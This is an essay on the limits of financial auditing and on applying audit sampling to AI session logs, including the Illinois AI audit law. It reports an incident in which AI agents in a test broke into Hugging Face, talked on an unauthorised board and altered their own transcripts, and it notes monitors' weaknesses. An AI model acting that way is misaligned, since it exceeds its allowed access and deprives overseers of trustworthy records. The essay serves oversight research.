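The committee also pointed out that any check can lead to another. If a customer confirms a debt, the auditor could inspect the customer's books, ask the customer's own auditor about them, verify that auditor's signature, and so on. Each step would add some confidence and some cost, but none would produce certainty. An auditor must stop somewhere, and the committee thought he could reasonably stop when a document looked genuine and he had no grounds for suspicion.

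Some people suggested that auditors should at least guarantee to find "massive" frauds. The committee accepted that a larger fraud is usually easier to detect, because it affects more accounts, lasts longer and involves more people who might talk. But it argued that skilful collusion could hide a fraud of any size. It also warned that even a detailed audit, which examines far more transactions than usual, can miss forged or unrecorded ones. Software that reads every record can miss them too.

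The committee added that audits deter some frauds. This is plausible, and it is a fair objection to judging auditors only by famous failures. Official reports don't record the cases where a manager decided not to invent sales because the auditor would write to the customers.

### The critics' answer

Critics mostly accept that auditors cannot find every fraud, but complain that they missed ones they should have found. DeGette said Ernst & Young had failed to notice that $370 million of cash, $740 million of goodwill (the amount a company pays for a business beyond the value of its assets) and $1 billion of property were false. The cash is the most damaging of these, because an auditor can ask the bank. Managers can defeat even this test, as the false bank office at Equity Funding shows, but doing so takes much more work than altering an invoice.

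The committee's findings support the critics in the Equity Funding case. If customary procedures would probably have caught the fraud, either the auditors did not carry them out properly or they were unlucky. Two committee members objected to publishing the report while lawsuits were continuing, partly because readers might conclude from the lack of recommended changes that the audits were deficient. That is a natural conclusion, although the committee did not try to assess fault.

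The defence is also partly circular, because auditors say they are responsible only for following the standards, but for most of the twentieth century the profession wrote those standards itself. Before 1939, auditors did not generally attend stock counts, so an auditor could follow normal practice and still accept millions of dollars of nonexistent goods. During the McKesson hearings, the SEC's lawyers asked whether auditors should check that a client's trading partners exist, and how far they should go to prove that invoices are genuine. The profession addressed stock and receivables only after the fraud had become a public scandal.

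James Greenwood, the chairman of the HealthSouth hearing, said that the company had paid Ernst & Young more for "pristine audits", which were separate inspections of its operations, than for auditing its accounts. He asked how the firm could stay independent while doing this work. A firm that depends on a client's goodwill has a reason to accept an easy explanation, but the fees do not prove that this happened at HealthSouth, since an independent auditor could also have accepted the altered invoice.

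The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 responded to some of these complaints. It created the PCAOB, required chief executives to certify their companies' accounts, and made it a federal crime for company officers to mislead their auditors. *Accounting's Big Lie*, by the American watchdog group POGO, argues that the law left auditing's fundamental problem intact.

The profession's argument is convincing about the limits of any test, but it is a weak excuse for omitting an inexpensive one. The committee came close to this view when it concluded that auditors have an obligation to discover material frauds that customary procedures can discover. It also recommended rewriting the standard, which it thought put too much emphasis on what auditors could not do. Under that rule, an auditor could reasonably miss Equity Funding's secret control of a company in Panama, but would have a much harder time explaining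 why he had accepted a list of loans without names.

The courts have not settled how the rule applies to HealthSouth. Insurance Journal (2009) reported that Ernst & Young settled with investors without admitting wrongdoing. Shareholders also pursued a claim on the company's behalf. They argued that the firm had promised in its contract reasonable assurance that the accounts were free of material misstatement caused by management fraud. If managers' fraud excused the auditor, they said, that promise would be worthless and auditors would have a "free pass" for malpractice.

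The claim went to three arbitrators, who heard 14 witnesses in person over 81 days and another 61 by video. In December 2012 they dismissed it before Ernst & Young had to present its defence. They held that the officials had committed the fraud as part of their jobs and for the company's benefit, so the company was at least as much at fault as an auditor who failed to detect it. On that reasoning, they did not need to decide whether a competent audit would have found the fraud. The Alabama Supreme Court let the decision stand in 2014, without saying whether the arbitrators had applied the state's law correctly.

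## Applying audit sampling and analytics to AI systems in use

Companies that run AI systems can log what those systems do, much as a business keeps a ledger. The log of one session might contain everything the user typed, everything the system wrote, and any action it took, such as sending an email. A popular service can produce millions of sessions a month, too many for people to read, so anyone checking the system has to rely on samples and software, as financial auditors do. Some researchers and lawmakers want outside auditors to examine AI developers, and financial auditing is one of the examples they draw on.

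### What the proposals borrow from financial auditing

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes independent audits of the companies that develop the most capable AI systems. Auditors would see confidential information, check a company's claims about safety and security, and judge its practices against outside standards. The system card, in which a developer describes a model's behaviour and risks, would correspond to the accounts, and the developer's safeguards would correspond to internal controls. The proposal also includes a body like the PCAOB to oversee the auditors.

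Financial auditors tell readers how much assurance an opinion gives, and Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to do the same on a four-level scale. An audit at the first level takes a few weeks or months and relies heavily on what the company says. At the fourth level, auditors would check continuously and could rule out serious deception by the company. The top two levels are not yet feasible. At the lower two, auditors may catch mistakes but are less likely to catch deliberate deception.

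Brundage and colleagues make many of the arguments against their own model. Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal, paid its auditor about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, so the auditor risked losing a lot of income if it upset its client. The paper also notes that financial audits have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud and can turn into box-ticking. A critic could add that accountants have had more than a century to agree on what a correct balance is, while standards for AI safety are new, so an AI auditor may have little to check a company against. A clean report could then reassure the public more than the audit justifies.

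One argument for auditing AI systems is that public disclosure is not enough. Some details are trade secrets or would help attackers, and without an auditor the public has only the company's word for them. This is a good reason to let outsiders see confidential records, but it does not show that sampling and software will work as well on those records as on a ledger.

### The Illinois audit law

Illinois will require annual audits of some AI developers from 2028 under SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026. The law is the first in any American state to require outside audits of AI models, according to the law firm DLA Piper's guide, *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). It covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation*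 (2026). A company that first qualifies later has 90 days before the requirement applies, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

Each developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and the auditor checks whether it did. According to Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, the auditor's report must identify material deviations, assess the developer's internal controls and describe the auditor's methods. The audit resembles a test of controls more than a test of details. If a developer followed its framework exactly but its AI system broke other rules in thousands of sessions, the auditor could still truthfully report that the developer had complied with the framework.

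The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may redact the auditor's report before publishing it or sending it to the state. DLA Piper found no provision that explicitly entitles the state to the full version. The developer must keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards, so investigators may be able to obtain it later. DLA Piper also notes that the law does not define "internal controls". Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a repeat, the larger of which is at most 0.6 per cent of a covered company's annual revenue.

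Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that the law also protects employees who raise safety concerns. This protection could matter as much as the audit, as the employee's warning to HealthSouth's auditors suggests.

### Sampling ten million sessions

The terms of financial auditing fit session logs fairly well. Each session log is a record, and the month's sessions are the population. A deviation is a session that breaks a stated rule, such as a rule that the system must not send a customer's personal data to an outsider without the customer's approval. An automated monitor that reads every session and flags suspicious ones is a full-population test.

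Suppose a monitor reads 10 million sessions and flags 0.1 per cent, or 10,000. Staff investigate these, and many may turn out to be false alarms. That leaves 9,990,000 unflagged sessions. Reviewers read 3,000 of them, chosen at random, and find no breach. By the formula for a control test with no deviations, the upper bound on the breach rate at 95 per cent confidence is

1 − 0.05^(1/3,000) ≈ 0.1 per cent.

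A rate of 0.1 per cent would still mean about 10,000 breaches among the unflagged sessions, as many as all the sessions the monitor flagged.

This calculation assumes that the reviewers recognise every breach they read. If they miss half, they have a 50 per cent chance of detecting the breach in a session that contains one. The auditor then solves (1 − p/2)^3,000 = 0.05, which doubles the bound to 0.2 per cent. In general, the auditor divides the bound by the share of breaches that reviewers recognise.

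| Share of breaches recognised | Upper bound on the breach rate | Breaches possible among unflagged sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.10% | 10,000 |
| 75% | 0.13% | 13,300 |
| 50% | 0.20% | 20,000 |
| 10% | 1.00% | 100,000 |

The auditor can estimate the share of breaches that reviewers catch by adding known breaches to the sessions they read. If they catch 50 out of 100, the best estimate is a half, but the true share could be as low as about 41 per cent, which would raise the upper bound on the breach rate to 0.24 per cent. Reading 6,000 sessions instead of 3,000 makes up for reviewers who miss half of all breaches at random, but it doesn't help with a kind of breach that they never recognise.

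Rare breaches are harder to find by sampling. If only ten unflagged sessions contain a breach, a random sample of 3,000 has a 0.3 per cent chance of including at least one, and reviewers would have to read about 2.6 million sessions for a 95 per cent chance. Even ten breaches may be too many if each could do great harm. An earlier version of the Illinois bill defined catastrophic risk partly in terms of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion of property damage.

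A session with an AI system, unlike an invoice, has no recorded amount that limits the harm it can do. The auditor can therefore bound the number of breaches, but needs other evidence to bound the damage.

### Checking that the log is complete

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a colleague from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI studying the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

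Even counting the records required deciding what a record was. The data from the board had 1.2 million entries, but about 87 per cent were fragments of some 6,000 files. An auditor who sampled entries at random would have read mostly fragments.

The investigators also needed transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI first supplied about 285, selected by searching for signs of the break-in. To see how much was missing, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen messages concerned the attack, and the investigators found transcripts for only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test with more messages and found that the first set of transcripts held roughly 30 per cent of the activity.

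OpenAI then ran a simpler search for every agent that had used the board, which brought the total to about 1,300 transcripts. In a new sample of 100 messages, METR found the exact action behind 93 and the likely source of another six. It concluded that the agents in the set had produced well over 95 per cent of the board's activity. That is a reasonable best estimate, but a sample of 100 with one untraced message can rule out only figures below about 95 per cent. Many transcripts had gaps, so METR thought the set captured a little over 90 per cent of the activity.

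This test works in the same direction as an audit that starts from despatch notes to find sales missing from the ledger. It relies on a second set of records, and it can't find agents that never used the board. For ordinary sessions, an auditor could compare the log with customers' bills or records of computing use, and ask the company to explain any difference.

The choice of population matters too. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test, so no sample of customers' sessions, however large, would have included them. Brundage and colleagues warn that a developer runs many models and internal versions at once, so an audit of its best-known product may miss a riskier model.

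### Reading the log with AI

A session with a customer might take five minutes to read, so a sample of 3,000 sessions would take 250 hours. Many of the transcripts in the Hugging Face case ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. A million tokens of English is roughly 750,000 words, which would take a person about 50 hours to read.

METR therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, do most of the reading. It searched every transcript for 12 kinds of behaviour, listed the relevant entries and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other AI agents read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of the rest, then wrote reports for the investigators. The process combined a full-population test, a ranking and a sample, and used about $400,000 of computing.

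The AI reviewers made serious mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The reviewers often accepted an agent's own view of its conduct too readily. The investigators tried to check the work, but the AI reviewers produced well over a thousand pages, and for three of the 12 searches the investigators had little time to use the latest results.

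About 5 per cent of the agents in the incident were also GPT-5.6 Sol. METR saw no specific case of the model lying in its analysis, but could not rule it out. An auditor could reduce this risk by having a model from another developer repeat part of the work, and by planting known breaches to measure how many each model misses.

METR says it could not have done the investigation in the time available without AI, which is convincing given the length of the transcripts. But the 0.1 per cent bound in the session example depends on the share of breaches the reviewers recognise, and METR did not have a measured rate for its AI reviewers across all 12 searches.

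### Agreeing on what counts as a breach

METR's results also show how much a definition can change a count. One search found that at least 20 per cent of the agents clearly showed interest in tampering with their own transcripts. Earlier estimates of around 50 per cent used looser criteria and included some other forms of tampering.

The rule about personal data has similar difficulties. Reviewers might disagree about whether a customer's first name counts, or whether approval given last week still applies. If the reviewers decide that one of the 3,000 sessions is a breach, the upper bound rises from 0.10 to 0.16 per cent, or from about 10,000 breaches to 15,800. As in a test of controls, the auditor should settle such cases before drawing the sample. The auditor should also have two people read some sessions separately to see how often they disagree.

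Developers can also make their results look better by choosing an easy rule. The auditor in Illinois will check a developer against a framework the developer wrote. Brundage and colleagues accept that verifying trivial claims has limited value, so they want auditors to apply outside standards as well. Until those standards are more settled, two developers could report the same breach rate for rules of very different strictness.

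### Evidence from outside the system

A session log may show that the system refunded a customer $80. The auditor can compare this with the company's bank statement or ask the customer, as a financial auditor confirms a debt. Without such evidence, the auditor has only the company's own record, and the forged papers at HealthSouth and McKesson show that such records can agree with each other and still be false.

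METR's investigators had some outside evidence. Hugging Face reported that it had cut off the agents' access on 13 July, and the transcripts matched that date. The investigators relied on OpenAI for other facts, including its statement that the transcripts were unredacted. They could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves.

The transcripts were not fully reliable either, because agents had altered small parts of about 7 per cent of them. The alterations METR found were obvious, but it could not rule out subtler ones. An auditor should therefore ask whether the system under audit could have changed its own log, and test the controls meant to prevent this.

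Many sessions have no outside record to check them against. If a system gives someone dangerous medical advice, the only other evidence may be the user's memory. User complaints can help, but people do not complain about harm they have not noticed. The system's own account may also become less useful as models change. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol.

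### Changes between audits

Developers often change AI systems. They may alter the standing instructions, loosen a filter or add a tool without replacing the underlying model. Brundage and colleagues call the result configuration drift, and warn that an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks.

Suppose the company loosened a filter near the end of the month, so that 9 million of the 10 million sessions ran under the old settings and 1 million under the new ones. A random sample of 3,000 would include about 300 of the newer sessions. If all 300 are clean, the upper bound on the breach rate under the new settings is 1 per cent, which allows about 10,000 breaches in those 1 million sessions. The company's future sessions will all run under the new settings, which are the ones the auditor knows least about.

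The auditor would need to read 3,000 sessions run under the new settings to get a bound of 0.1 per cent for them. Repeating this for 12 changes a year would require 36,000 sessions. Brundage and colleagues suggest monitoring automatically for changes, reviewing the important ones, and stating the conditions under which each finding holds. Illinois requires an audit only once a year, so readers of the audit report will need to know which settings the auditor tested and whether the developer still uses them.

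### Breaches that cluster

Breaches may come in groups, because one faulty update or one customer's unusual task can cause thousands of them. The 0.1 per cent bound still holds if the auditor draws individual sessions at random, since each session has the same chance of selection wherever the breaches are.

An auditor who takes the shortcut of sampling customers rather than individual sessions can easily miss breaches concentrated in a few accounts. Suppose he draws 30 customers at random and reads 100 sessions from each. If all the breaches are in the accounts of 1 per cent of customers, there is a 74 per cent chance (0.99^30) that he picks none of those customers. If those accounts hold 1 per cent of all sessions, and a tenth of those sessions contain a breach, the overall breach rate is 0.1 per cent. A random sample of 3,000 individual sessions would then miss every breach only about 5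 per cent of the time.

An auditor who reads sessions one at a time can also miss how they are related. METR found single messages hard to interpret until it knew which agents had written and read them. An auditor who finds one breach should therefore look for related sessions from the same customer, day or version of the system, just as a financial auditor would check every order from a week when the manager was ill.

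### An auditor independent of the developer

METR took no payment from OpenAI, although it accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. These did not include whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective or whether its planned changes would work. OpenAI could also redact non-public information from the report and comment on its tone.

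METR also acknowledged that it did not want to discourage other developers from inviting investigators, and that this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stood by its conclusions. A critic could fairly object that OpenAI gained credit for an independent investigation while controlling much of what the public could read.

However, OpenAI supplied far more data after METR pointed out the gaps, and METR says this significantly changed its report. Another company could refuse to supply more. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, METR acknowledges that a wider investigation into how training produced the behaviour could take weeks or months. Companies may be unwilling to volunteer for that after an embarrassing incident.

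The Illinois law reduces this dependence by giving the auditor a right to the materials it needs. DLA Piper reports that the law also has provisions on the auditor's independence and experience. But the developer still hires the auditor, as companies do in financial auditing. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosing financial ties, requiring a waiting period before people move between auditors and developers, and looking for other ways to pay for audits. A public body could choose the auditor and charge the developer for the work.
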